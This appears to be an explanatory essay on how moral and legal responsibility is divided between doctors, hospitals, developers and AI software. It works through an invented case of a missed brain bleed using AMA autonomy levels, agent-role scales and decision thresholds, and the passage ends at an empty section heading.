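# How moral agency and responsibility are divided between people and AI systems as decisions become more autonomous

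## Moral agency, responsibility and a running case

Moral philosophers and ethicists of technology study how moral responsibility is divided between people and AI systems in decisions where software does work that a person used to do, such as reading a medical scan or steering a car. When such a decision harms someone, the people involved include those who built the software, those who bought it and those whose job was to watch it. Philosophers disagree about which of them deserve blame, whether the software itself could ever deserve any, and whether some harms leave nobody to blame. They developed most of the vocabulary in this dispute before computers existed, to discuss adults, children, animals and companies, and it carries assumptions from those cases.

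The following case is invented. A seventy-year-old woman who takes a blood thinner falls and hits her head. The emergency department orders a head scan, which shows a small bleed at the surface of the brain. The bleed appears as a thin bright line that a careful reader would probably catch, but nobody does. The hospital sends her home, she keeps taking the blood thinner, and the bleed grows overnight. She survives but loses the use of her right arm. If anyone had reported the bleed, the doctors would have stopped the drug and monitored her, and she would have recovered.

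Three versions of the case differ in who read the scan. In the first, a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, read it alone and reported it clear. Most people would look to her first when assigning responsibility. In the second, software examined the scan and advised that there was no bleed, and the radiologist looked, agreed and signed. She still made the decision, though the advice may have influenced her. In the third, the software read the scan, issued the report and released the patient. No doctor opened the images, so no person misjudged the woman's scan. Real systems fall at many points between these three.

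### Moral agents and moral patients

A moral agent is a being who can act rightly or wrongly and whom others can fairly praise or blame for it. *Moral Agent*, a teaching page from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, ties moral agency to the ability to tell right from wrong, and adds that children may have little or none of that ability. A moral patient is a being whom others can wrong. Philosophers usually call this standing moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, something has this status if it matters morally "for its own sake". The radiologist and the woman with the bleed are each both agent and patient, as nearly all adults are, which makes the two notions easy to confuse.

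An infant has moral status without being a moral agent. If the head scan had belonged to a three-month-old, a careless reading would have wronged her just as surely. But if she had slapped the keyboard from a parent's lap and deleted the report, nobody would blame her for what followed. Most people give infants the highest moral status, as an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry notes, though philosophers have found it very hard to explain why without giving the same status to most animals.

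A company may be the reverse case, a moral agent without being a moral patient in the way a person is. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some companies are fit for others to hold responsible. An entity passes his test if it can make judgements about right and wrong and act on them, has the information it needs to make them, and controls its choices. A firm with a working ethics committee and compliance department can pass, and outsiders can challenge its conduct with reasons and get reasons back. Yet hardly anyone thinks that dissolving the firm wrongs it as killing a person wrongs the person. According to *Zombies Incorporated*, a paper on the moral standing of companies, many philosophers accept companies as moral agents and few accept them as moral patients on a par with humans, with Silver and Schwitzgebel among the dissenters. The paper's own position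 is that companies probably have no conscious experience and so only mimic agency, although there are practical reasons to keep holding them responsible. The company is therefore a more contested example than the infant, but whether software is a moral agent and whether it is a moral patient still need separate answers.

### What "responsible" can mean

Being causally responsible for an outcome means having contributed to it, with or without fault. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on AI, gives the example of a scientist working with a glass tube of poison. A fly gets into her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but nobody would condemn her. If she had dropped the tube to kill them, she would be morally responsible as well.

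A missed bleed fits this a little awkwardly, because missing something is an omission and philosophers disagree about whether an absence can cause anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* suggests that even if omissions are not strictly causes, it can be enough that the harm would not have happened if the person had done what she left undone. By that test, the radiologist who read the scan alone is causally responsible for the lost arm. In the case where the software decided, the software is causally responsible, and so is whoever connected it to the discharge system. Causal responsibility is so broad that even the kitchen floor has some.

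Moral responsibility also requires that someone be a fitting target of praise, blame or a demand for an answer. A radiologist who skimmed the images because her shift was ending is such a target, but one who looked carefully and missed a line that most of her colleagues would also have missed may well not be.

Legal responsibility, or liability, is a duty in law to compensate or to suffer a penalty, and it does not always require fault. List describes strict liability, under which the owner or operator of a system pays for the harm it does even if nobody was negligent. Several parties can also be liable at once. *Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022), which examines software that advises doctors on cancer treatment, notes that in German hospitals the treating doctor, the medical director, the hospital or all of them may be liable for a bad result, depending on the contracts. Software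 cannot pay compensation, so if the woman is to receive money for her arm, a person or an organisation must be legally required to pay it, even where the software decided and no doctor looked.

Blame has drawn more attention than any other response within moral responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that blame is a response to the quality of another person's will. We resent an injury done out of contempt far more than the same injury done by accident. On this view, the woman's resentment is fitting if the radiologist did not care enough to look properly. Moritz Schlick had earlier argued that the point of blame and punishment is to change future conduct, not to pay back past wrongs. On his view, blaming the radiologist makes sense insofar as it will lead her, or others like her, to read future scans better. R. Jay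 Wallace objected that theories of this type leave out the attitude involved in blame, which is directed at what a particular person did.

Strawson's account also distinguishes excuses from exemptions. An excuse shows that a person who is generally open to blame does not deserve it this time, which may be true of the radiologist. An exemption applies to a being that is not open to blame at all, such as the infant at the keyboard, because nobody could reasonably demand better of it.

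Answerability is harder to define because philosophers use the word in several ways. Here it means owing the people affected an explanation and a response, which one can owe without being at fault. Suppose the line on the scan was so faint that no competent reader would have seen it. The radiologist who signed the report would still owe the woman an account of what she looked at and why she called it clear. If the software made the decision, the hospital that let it discharge patients is the natural one to answer the woman's questions, whether or not anyone there did wrong.

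All of this looks backward from the harm, but "responsible" also has a forward-looking use, as when we say that a parent is responsible for a child's safety. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* calls this role responsibility, meaning the duties that come with a position. The scientist's duties include checking her tubes for cracks. Before the woman fell, the radiologist had a duty to read scans carefully, and the hospital had a duty to find out how often the software missed small bleeds before relying on it. The chapter argues that handing decisions to software makes these duties heavier for its developers, because they often cannot predict what it will decide in a given case. The two senses of responsibility are connected, because a person who neglects such a duty may later deserve blame.

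### The control condition and the knowledge condition

Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame for a harm she caused if and only if she meets two conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The control condition is that she could have affected the outcome in the relevant way. The knowledge condition is that she knew, or should have known, what her act might bring about.

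A person can have an ordinary excuse because she lacked either knowledge or control, even if she had the other. Suppose the radiologist sees the bleed at once and sends an urgent alert, but the hospital's network and telephones have failed and she cannot reach the ward before the woman goes home. She knew everything she needed to know but could not change what happened. Or suppose a technician has filed another patient's scan under the woman's name, and the radiologist reads it carefully and correctly reports it clear. Nothing interfered with her judgement or her freedom to act on it, but she did not know the scan was another patient's.

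Philosophers have long disagreed about how much control a person needs to be responsible for an action. In a 1969 paper, Harry Frankfurt imagined a man named Jones who decides for himself to do something, while another man, Black, stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Black never has to step in. It seems Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he still seems responsible because he acted on his own. Critics doubt that the example removes every alternative, but it persuaded many philosophers to examine how the action came about more than what else the person might have done.

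The knowledge condition is also hard to apply because ignorance is sometimes a person's own fault. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, John presses a wall button, thinking it is a light switch, and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks her arm. John's ignorance would be a poor excuse if he had thrown away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button. Similarly, in the case of the mixed-up scan, the radiologist's excuse weakens if the date of birth on the images was plainly wrong and she never checked it.

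Michael Zimmerman turned this observation into an argument that blame is justified much less often than people think. Suppose the radiologist missed the bleed because she had skipped a training session on faint bleeds. Her ignorance excuses her unless she is to blame for it. On Zimmerman's view, she is to blame for skipping the session only if she knew at the time that skipping it was wrong and might leave her ignorant. If she sincerely thought the session was a waste of time, we must look for an earlier lapse that led to that belief and apply the same test to it. The search stops only at something she did knowing it was wrong, and there may be no such act. His opponents reply with cases of forgetting, such as a babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and feeds her the wrong food. The babysitter seems blameworthy, although she was not thinking of the allergy at the time. Saying that someone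 "should have known" assumes the opponents are right, and it is difficult to see how medicine could do without that standard.

Philosophers also disagree about how specific the knowledge must be. Some require a belief that this particular kind of event could follow, while others require only a belief that someone might come to harm. The managers who let the software discharge patients by itself knew it would occasionally miss a bleed. They did not know it would miss this woman's, and may never have thought about thin bleeds in people on blood thinners. They meet the knowledge condition on the looser reading, but probably not on the strict one. Applying strict readings of both conditions to everyone involved can lead to a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone seemingly should be responsible though no one meets the conditions.

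### What it would mean to divide responsibility

Dividing responsibility between a radiologist and a piece of software can mean two things. It may mean sharing out a fixed amount, so that the more one party bears, the less is left for the others. Or it may mean that several parties are responsible for the same harm, each possibly in full.

Compensation works in the first way. If the woman's losses come to €400,000 and a court puts €100,000 of that on the software's maker, the hospital owes €300,000. Blame may not work like this. Suppose two radiologists had each skimmed the scan separately and reported it clear, when a correct report from either would have saved the arm. Each did exactly what she would have done alone, with the same lack of care, so it is hard to believe that having a second reader halves her blame. But that would follow if blame came in a fixed amount, and the hospital could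 reduce each reader's share further by adding a third careless one.

A person might still be less responsible when others are also involved, even if the fixed-amount view is wrong. Neither miss alone would have led to the woman losing her arm, so perhaps each radiologist contributed less to the harm than a lone reader would have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers think adding contributors can lower the degree to which each one caused an outcome, and with it each one's responsibility. But this reduction would come from the size of the radiologist's own contribution, so it would be the same if the other miss had come from a broken machine that nobody could blame.

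A person's contribution can also be the wrong measure of responsibility. Christopher Kutz gives the example of the Allied bombing of Dresden, which used far more aircraft than destroying the city required, so each pilot could plausibly say his own bombs made no difference. Kutz concludes that we should judge the pilots by what they intended when they took part. His proposal suits people who pursue a common plan, but its implications are less clear for a radiologist and a software company, who share the aim of reading scans well and never meant any harm.

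The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, and nearly two hundred people died. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was poorly designed. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats this as a problem of many hands, in which several people were morally responsible and it is difficult to find out who was responsible for what, and how far. List discusses the same ferry and worries that the responsibility of all the individuals, taken together, may be less than the deaths warrant, which is a reason to hold the company responsible too. His worry assumes that responsibility can be added up and compared with a total. Someone who rejects that assumption can still blame the company, but needs a different reason.

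The ambiguity also matters in practice. Bleher and Braun connect the spread of responsibility in hospitals with the bystander effect, the finding that people in a group may each fail to act because none of them feels responsible enough. A radiologist who believes that the software now carries half the responsibility may check scans less carefully. If responsibility is a fixed amount, her belief could be correct, and each task that passes to the software would reduce her share. If it is not, the maker could be fully responsible for the missed bleed and the radiologist no less responsible than before. Anyone who wants to quantify each party's share, or to say what a doctor still answers for after handing over the decision, has to choose between these two views.

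## Levels of decision autonomy in diagnosis and treatment

A doctor's remaining responsibility for a decision depends on how much of it she handed over to software. Engineers began building scales of decision autonomy in the 1970s, and doctors now have their own. These scales grade how much of a decision a system carries out before a person judges the individual case.

### From the seabed to the hospital

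The best-known early scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people could work with computers to control underwater vehicles and mechanical arms. It has ten levels. At the lowest, a person does the whole job. Around the middle, the computer chooses an action and tells the operator in time to stop it. At the highest, the computer does the job and also decides whether to tell anyone. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and never meant the scale as guidance for designers. Others built on it anyway, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of AI systems that companies build for their own use, places the levels of driving automation in the same tradition.

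A single number doesn't show which part of the job the computer does. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an option and acting on it. For the woman with the head injury, the stages would be taking the scan, noticing the thin bright line, deciding whether to admit or discharge her, and sending her home. A hospital could fully automate the analysis and leave the discharge entirely to a doctor. Parasuraman and his co-authors also pointed out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A radiologist who used to search the images herself may now spend her day checking software's searches, which calls for a different kind of attention.

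### The American Medical Association's categories

The American Medical Association (AMA) grades medical software for billing. It publishes Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes American doctors use to tell insurers what they did for a patient. An appendix sorts software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous categories, and divides the autonomous category into three levels. Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* that a CPT code describes a doctor's work, including the time, skill and judgement it takes, so when software does some of that work, the code should show how much is left for the doctor. Utah, by contrast, has legal classes for clinical AI.

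Only one CPT code for AI software existed in 2021. The CPT Editorial Panel has since accepted 43, for uses including eye disease and insulin dosing, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. The panel revised the appendix that classifies this software in May 2026 because applicants and reviewers wanted clearer boundaries, especially between assistive and augmentative software.

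The AMA's revised *CPT Appendix S* classes software as assistive if it presents medically relevant data without turning it into a score or classification or drawing a conclusion. *Valuing diagnostic AI*, a 2025 proposal on paying for such software, gives the example of a program that highlights a suspicious patch on a chest X-ray. A doctor must still interpret the image and write the report. Frank and his co-authors say that assistive software does not reduce the doctor's work at all, although it may draw her attention to something she would have missed.

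Augmentative software produces a number or category that differs in kind from its input data, such as a risk score. Software that only adds, averages or measures the data does not qualify. One augmentative program estimates from a heart scan how well blood flows through the coronary arteries. It draws no conclusion about the patient, so the doctor has to decide what the estimate means for treatment.

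Autonomous software interprets data and produces its output without a doctor's involvement. The AMA's example is a program that examines images of the retina. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a doctor judges whether to carry it out. At Level II, the action goes ahead by default, but the doctor must first have a reasonable opportunity to stop it, for instance through an alert. At Level III, the software starts the action by itself and continues unless a doctor intervenes. The doctor's remaining task is to review the software's performance, typically over many actions.

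The table applies all five to the woman's scan, assuming that the software misses the bleed each time.

| Category | What the software does | What the doctor still does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Marks places on the images that might show a bleed, but leaves the thin bright line unmarked | Reads the whole scan, decides whether there is a bleed and writes the report |
| Augmentative | Calculates a bleed-risk score and places the woman in the lowest band | Decides what the score means for a patient who has hit her head and takes a blood thinner |
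| Autonomous, Level I | Concludes that there is no bleed and recommends sending her home | Accepts or rejects the recommendation |
| Autonomous, Level II | Concludes that there is no bleed, schedules her discharge and alerts the doctor | Can cancel the discharge before it takes effect |
| Autonomous, Level III | Concludes that there is no bleed and discharges her | Reviews the software's performance across many patients and can step in |

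The case in which software advised that there was no bleed, and the radiologist looked and agreed, belongs at Level I. The AMA calls such software autonomous because it reaches a diagnosis without a doctor's help, although most people would call a program that only gives advice an assistant. In the revised appendix, "automatically" describes only how the software gets from input to output. The three levels differ in what must happen before that output affects the patient.

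The move from Level I to Level II probably makes the biggest difference for the woman, because it reverses what happens when the doctor does nothing. If the doctor is called away, she goes home at Level II, whereas at Level I she waits in the emergency department, which is unpleasant but may save her arm.

The revision also changed what the AMA expects of doctors. The earlier wording, in the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), required a doctor's "action" before anyone carried out a suggestion from Level I software. Clicking a button counts as an action even if the doctor hasn't thought first. The new text calls for her "judgment" instead. For Level III software, the earlier text said only that a doctor would have to take the initiative to contest what the software did. The new text adds that she must oversee the software and review its performance.

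### Grading the user's role

Another kind of scale grades the part left to the person. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, wrote theirs for AI agents, programs that take actions such as searching the web or running code to complete a task for a user. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they name five roles:

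- An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over its part at any time.
- A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads, and may have no means of taking over.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission for something consequential.
- An observer can watch the agent and switch it off, but cannot otherwise influence it.

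The same label can mean different things on these scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, also covers a scale on which the AI is the person's "consultant". *Valuing diagnostic AI* uses "Level I" for assistive software, but the AMA uses it for software that is already autonomous. When a hospital reports a "Level I system", readers therefore can't tell how autonomous it is unless the hospital names the scale.

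Grading the user's role captures differences that the AMA's scale misses. Imagine two hospitals whose software reads head scans and recommends whether to discharge the patient. In one, the radiologist can ask which images the software relied on, tell it to re-examine the surface of the brain, and edit the draft report. In the other, the radiologist sees only the recommendation and can either approve or reject it. The output is the same, so the AMA would put both systems at Level I. On the scale of Feng and his co-authors, the first radiologist is roughly a collaborator and the second an approver. This difference bears on the control condition because, although both radiologists could have refused the discharge, the first had far better means of discovering that she should.

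The AMA's scale has the advantage of showing what happens when nobody responds. Level II software goes ahead unless somebody objects, and no role on the other scale quite fits it, because an approver's agent waits for permission. Level III doesn't match the observer role well either, because a doctor at Level III may step in to change one patient's treatment, while an observer can only shut down everything the agent is doing.

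The scale's definition of a user also causes difficulties. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, which they say may be another AI system. If a hospital's scheduling program requests the reading of the woman's scan, that program is the user. The software could then have an "approver" even though no person approves anything. And if an emergency doctor requests the reading while a radiologist checks it, the scale has only one role for two people with different duties.

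Their central argument is that autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable the system is. They illustrate this with an imaginary agent that researches the economic effects of AI, keeping its model, its tools and the user's request the same at all five levels. At the lowest level it suggests search terms while the user does the research, and at the highest it delivers a finished report. In medicine, this means that somebody chose how much autonomy the software had when it handled the woman's scan. The hospital that let it discharge patients could have limited the same program to recommendations. The people who made that choice can be responsible for it even if none of them saw her images.

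The autonomy test they propose fits this argument less well. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help, then adds user involvement until the agent succeeds at a set rate, and assigns the level according to the help it needed. Software that misses too many bleeds when it works alone would need a doctor's help to pass, so it would receive a lower level even if a hospital lets it discharge patients with no doctor involved. For responsibility, the help a system actually gets matters at least as much as the help it needs, and the worst arrangement is one in which a system needs a doctor's help but doesn't get it.

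### Acting alone and governing oneself

"Autonomy" has an older meaning in moral philosophy. Immanuel Kant argued in the 1780s that a will is autonomous when it follows laws it gives itself through reason, and not when something outside it, including a mere desire, directs it. An autonomous person in this sense can ask whether she has good reason to do what she is about to do, and can act on the answer. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a strong notion of this kind, which philosophers treat as the basis of responsibility and personhood, from a weaker technical one, in which a system is autonomous to some degree relative to human control.

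Technical autonomy and the ability to govern oneself by reasons can exist separately. A trainee radiologist whose supervisor checks every report before release has very little technical autonomy, but she still weighs reasons, and she deserves blame if she invents a finding to save time. An implanted defibrillator, by contrast, detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock without anyone reviewing the decision. That is about as much technical autonomy as a medical device can have, yet no one thinks the defibrillator governs itself by reasons.

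The AMA chose the word "autonomous" for practical reasons that don't depend on whether the software can govern itself. The code for the retina program originally described the service as "automated", and the panel changed this to "autonomous" in February 2022. Frank and colleagues explain that "automated" suggested a gain in efficiency. It also suggested that the analysis might run on every patient's images without anyone judging that the particular patient needed it, which would make it unclear whether the service was medically necessary. They add that their terms are not meant to imply that software replaces the physician.

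A system is not responsible for a decision merely because it acted alone. An automatic defibrillator acts without a person's prior review, but it is not a moral agent. A more careful argument for a system's responsibility would claim that the particular system can recognise moral reasons and govern its conduct by them. This could be true of some systems, but the evidence would have to come from what the system is able to do, not from its level of technical autonomy.

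The imaginary research agent is the same program at every level, so if acting alone were enough for responsibility, a hospital could create or abolish a moral agent by changing a setting. Müller writes that "responsibility implies autonomy, but not inversely". Inferring responsibility from acting alone reverses this implication. It also confuses two kinds of autonomy, because responsibility implies the strong kind, while acting without review shows only the technical kind.

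People can be responsible for the outcome of a case they did not judge. The people who tested the software, bought it or chose its level of autonomy also made decisions that affected the woman, so it would be a similar mistake to conclude that no one is responsible because no one judged her case.

### A doctor who approves everything

A radiologist using Level I software might accept every recommendation within three seconds, without opening the images. The AMA's category would not change, because it describes the software. She would also still be an approver on Feng and colleagues' scale, although they list "meaningless rubber stamping" among their open questions. They also compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that first needs a user's simple approval, and conclude that the risks are similar. Similarly, a patient whose doctor approves everything is in about as much danger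 as a patient whose case is handled by Level III software.

Responsibility differs even where the danger is the same. This radiologist had a duty to judge the woman's scan and the power to keep her in hospital, but did neither. At Level III, nobody is assigned to judge that particular scan, so nobody can be blamed for neglecting it, though the decision to set things up that way may deserve plenty of blame.

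How much blame she bears also depends on why she approves everything. She may be lazy. Or the hospital may send her 400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 72 seconds for each. She can then refuse any one discharge but cannot examine every scan with care, so much of the blame moves to whoever set the workload, though she might still be expected to protest. Or she may read every scan properly and always agree because the software has always been right. Her approval rate would be 100 per cent in all three cases, so the hospital could not tell from that figure whether she was exercising any judgement. In an AMA article about the 2025 codes, Richard Frank said that autonomous devices are "still going to be under the judgment of the prudent physician", but Level I only gives physicians the opportunity to exercise that judgement and cannot ensure that they do.

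### High autonomy in a trivial task

Feng and colleagues also describe an agent that runs continuously in the background without supervision but whose only tool is a calculator. It has high autonomy but can do very little. A medical equivalent might be software that books a repeat blood test whenever a result is borderline. It would probably count as Level III because it interprets results and starts a step in the patient's care by itself, but its typical mistake would only waste someone's morning. Level I software that recommends whether to discharge a woman on blood thinners has less autonomy, but its mistakes can contribute to the loss of an arm.

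Setting safeguards by autonomy level alone will therefore sometimes put them in the wrong place. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* states that higher levels of autonomy demand more rigorous controls. This makes sense within a single task, since reading head scans becomes more dangerous without a doctor's check. It can mislead across different tasks, because a rule based only on autonomy would put stricter controls on software that books blood tests than on software that advises on head injuries.

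A task that seems trivial can still have serious consequences. Filing scans is clerical work, and a program that does it unsupervised probably falls outside the AMA's categories, because its output is of no use in diagnosis. But a program can mix up two patients' scans as easily as a technician can, and the woman may lose her arm as a result. How much care people should take in setting up such a program depends on what could go wrong and how likely that is.

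### What a level shows about responsibility

Someone investigating the woman's injury would still want to know the level, because it indicates whom to question and what to ask. At Level II, somebody should have received an alert. The investigator can find out who that was, how long they had to respond, and whether anyone had told them that the software was weak on faint bleeds. These answers, which the level alone doesn't provide, bear directly on the control and knowledge conditions.

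What the doctor is responsible for also changes as the level rises, so her responsibility does not necessarily shrink steadily. With assistive software she must read this woman's scan well, and at Level III she must notice when the software is performing badly across patients. Suppose the woman is the first patient whom Level III software wrongly sends home. Unless the hospital has someone reread a sample of the scans, the doctor who reviews the software will learn of missed bleeds only when patients come back with them, and so far none has. She has had no reason to step in, and any blame belongs more plausibly to those who tested the software on too few faint bleeds or who let it discharge patients without checking how it had been tested. If the woman is the sixth such patient in two months, the reviewing doctor's failure to step in is much harder to justify.

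## The model of a rational choosing agent

Economists and computer scientists share a model of rational choice, and people often use it, knowingly or not, when they ask whether software "decided" to send the woman home. A rational choosing agent has options, beliefs about where each may lead, and preferences among the results, and it takes the option that those beliefs and preferences favour. The model gives a precise rule for when to treat a patient. It is much more doubtful that fitting the model also makes something an agent that could bear responsibility.

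### Beliefs, preferences and utility

The emergency doctor has two main options. She can stop the blood thinner and keep the woman in for monitoring, which counts here as treatment, or she can send her home. She does not know whether there is a bleed, so the model represents her belief as a probability, say 4 per cent. It also assumes that she can rank the possible results.

In *Utility Engineering*, a study of language models' values, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) call preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z.

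Completeness is a stronger requirement than it seems. The woman may be unable to say whether losing the use of her arm would be worse than losing some of her speech. This isn't indifference, because if she were indifferent, a small improvement to either prospect would settle the matter, and it probably wouldn't. Transitivity is easier to defend, using the money pump argument. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a euro to swap any of them for one she prefers. She starts with A and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, which leaves her with A again and three euros poorer.

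If an agent's preferences over a list of outcomes are coherent, we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. These numbers show only the order of preference. Going home well, needless treatment and a missed bleed could equally score 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1, so we can't yet say that one outcome is nine times as bad as another.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent's preferences between gambles can determine more about her utilities than their order. They added two conditions to completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that if an agent prefers x to y and y to z, some gamble with x and z as its possible outcomes is as good to her as y. Independence requires that if she prefers one gamble to another, she still does after we mix the same chance of some third outcome into both. Their theorem states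 that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if we can assign utilities to outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Her preferences fix these utilities except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also all that differs between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

We can now define "nine times as bad". Suppose the woman is indifferent between needless treatment for certain and a gamble with a one in nine chance of a missed bleed and otherwise a safe night at home. If needless treatment is one unit worse for her than going home well, a missed bleed must be nine units worse.

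The theorem derives the numbers from the agent's preferences, so it doesn't show that the agent has any numbers in mind or calculates anything. It also doesn't show where the preferences came from or whether they are good. Someone who wanted as many patients as possible to lose an arm could satisfy all four conditions. An agent can also fit the model without understanding or endorsing its own aims. A night porter might admit or discharge patients by following a card that a doctor wrote. If the doctor's preferences were coherent, the porter's decisions would fit the model as well as hers would, even if he had no idea what the card was for.

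### The treatment threshold

Doctors may not reason in this way, but the model shows what their decisions imply. Let p be the probability of a bleed, and count a correct decision as costing nothing. If the doctor treats, she is mistaken only when there is no bleed, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × 1. If she sends the woman home, she is mistaken only when there is a bleed, so the expected cost is p × 9. Treatment is better when 9p is greater than 1 − p, which means when

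p > 1/(1 + 9) = 10 per cent.

At a 4 per cent chance of a bleed, treating the woman has an expected loss of 0.96 and discharging her has one of 0.36, so she should go home. At 20 per cent the figures are 0.8 and 1.8, so she should stay. The threshold is 10 per cent, slightly below the gamble's one in nine, because treatment is needless only if there is no bleed. If missing a bleed were 4 times as bad as treating needlessly, the threshold would be 20 per cent, and if it were 19 times as bad, the threshold would be 5 per cent.

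The calculation separates how likely a bleed is from how bad each mistake would be. The radiologist is the expert on the likelihood, but the woman has at least as good a claim to decide how bad each mistake would be. If she lives alone and paints for a living, she may dread losing her right arm far more than a wasted night on a ward. Another patient, who had a stroke the last time someone stopped his blood thinner, may set the ratio much lower.

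### Who set the ratio

When the radiologist reads the scan without an AI system, nobody writes down how to weigh a missed bleed against a false alarm, but the people who could decide this are all in the building. The radiologist can report that a small bleed is possible, and the emergency doctor can ask the patient which mistake she fears more.

Assistive software already contains a trade-off of this kind, because its developer chose how suspicious a spot must look before the software marks it. The doctor still reads the whole scan, so she can apply her own trade-off instead. With augmentative software, a score of 8 per cent would let her apply her own threshold, but a score band may not. If the lowest band runs up to 15 per cent, she can't tell a patient at 1 per cent from one at 14 per cent, whom she would want to treat.

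At Level I, the software compares the probability with a threshold before the doctor sees anything. She can reject the recommendation to discharge, but to do so sensibly she would need to know whether the probability was 0.1 per cent or 9 per cent. Level II uses the same threshold, but the discharge goes ahead if the doctor does nothing. At Level III, the threshold determines what happens to the woman unless someone steps in.

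Nobody may ever have decided what this threshold should be. If an engineer picks the cut-off that produces the fewest errors on a set of test scans, a missed bleed and a needless treatment count as one error each, which means a ratio of 1 and a threshold of 50 per cent. For 1,000 patients who each have a 20 per cent chance of a bleed, sending them all home produces about 200 missed bleeds and treating them all produces about 800 needless treatments, so the engineer's rule sends them home. At a ratio of 9, the 200 missed bleeds weigh as much as 1,800 needless treatments, which is more than 800, so the hospital should treat everyone. The engineer can use this rule without believing that losing an arm is no worse than a night on a ward. The doctor may assume that the software reflects medical judgement, and the hospital may assume that the developer asked doctors. The developer has then made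 the value judgement instead of the doctor, without anyone deciding that it should.

Someone investigating the woman's injury would therefore want to see the probability as well as the result. If the software put her chance of a bleed at 0.1 per cent, it misread the scan, and the investigator would ask how it was tested. If it put the chance at 20 per cent and discharged her anyway, it may have read the scan reasonably but used an indefensible ratio. If it put the chance at 8 per cent with a threshold of 10 per cent, it did what a careful doctor with the same evidence and values would have done. In that case the hospital would still owe the woman an explanation, but perhaps nobody would deserve blame.

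Language models apply something like a trade-off ratio even when nobody gives them one. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, giving only each portfolio's expected return and riskiness and not saying how to weigh the two. All twelve were averse to risk, but the most averse was nearly four times as averse as the least. By the fitted formula, the least averse model would choose a portfolio with an expected return of 14 per cent and a standard deviation of 30 over one with an expected return of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 10, and the most averse would choose the second. A client who delegates the choice to a model therefore also lets it decide how to weigh risk against return, probably without knowing how it does so.

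Developers can set this attitude to risk deliberately. Buchanan and Foster retrained a small open model towards two targets for risk aversion, 0.0001 and 0.0045, and then measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on choices it had not seen in training. The experiment tested portfolio choices rather than decisions about patients, but it makes it harder for a developer to claim that the weighting was just whatever the training produced.

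### Having aims and owning them

In the standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A rational agent takes the action that it can expect to score best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived so far. Peris and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Models of Agency in AI Ethics Education*, trace this definition to von Neumann and Morgenstern and point out that it covers devices as simple as thermostats. They think it leaves out the most important part of human agency, deciding what to aim at.

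In Peris and Scantamburlo's account, which draws on Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, a person has original purposes and an AI system has derived ones. They compare the person to an archer and the system to the arrow. The archer can also stop and ask whether the target is worth hitting. Peris and Scantamburlo distinguish weak evaluation, which looks for the most effective means to an end, from strong evaluation, which judges whether the end and the means are worthy of the person choosing them. Their example is someone who jumps into the sea after a drowning child, knowing that both will probably die. Such a person may act inefficiently by every measure and still act on values that are fully their own.

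The contrast between original and derived purposes is less sharp than the archer example implies. The radiologist got her aim of finding bleeds from her teachers and her employer, so in one sense it came from outside too. It is presumably hers because she can question it. She can conclude that her department treats too many faint lines as bleeds, say so, and change how she reads scans. Software that applies a ratio of 9 to every patient cannot check whether 9 is right for a particular patient unless someone has built it to.

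This makes ownership a matter of what a system can do, and it could come in degrees. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities that make up agency, including representing the environment, having goals, planning, learning from surprises and doing all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room has several of these to a small degree. Chai and Railton note that people still set most of the final goals of AI systems, which are free mainly to form sub-goals and carry out plans. But they argue that agency doesn't require this, since agents in nature revise their final goals too. The difference that Peris and Scantamburlo describe therefore seems largely real for now, but it comes from how people build these systems and may not last.

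### List's case for free will in AI

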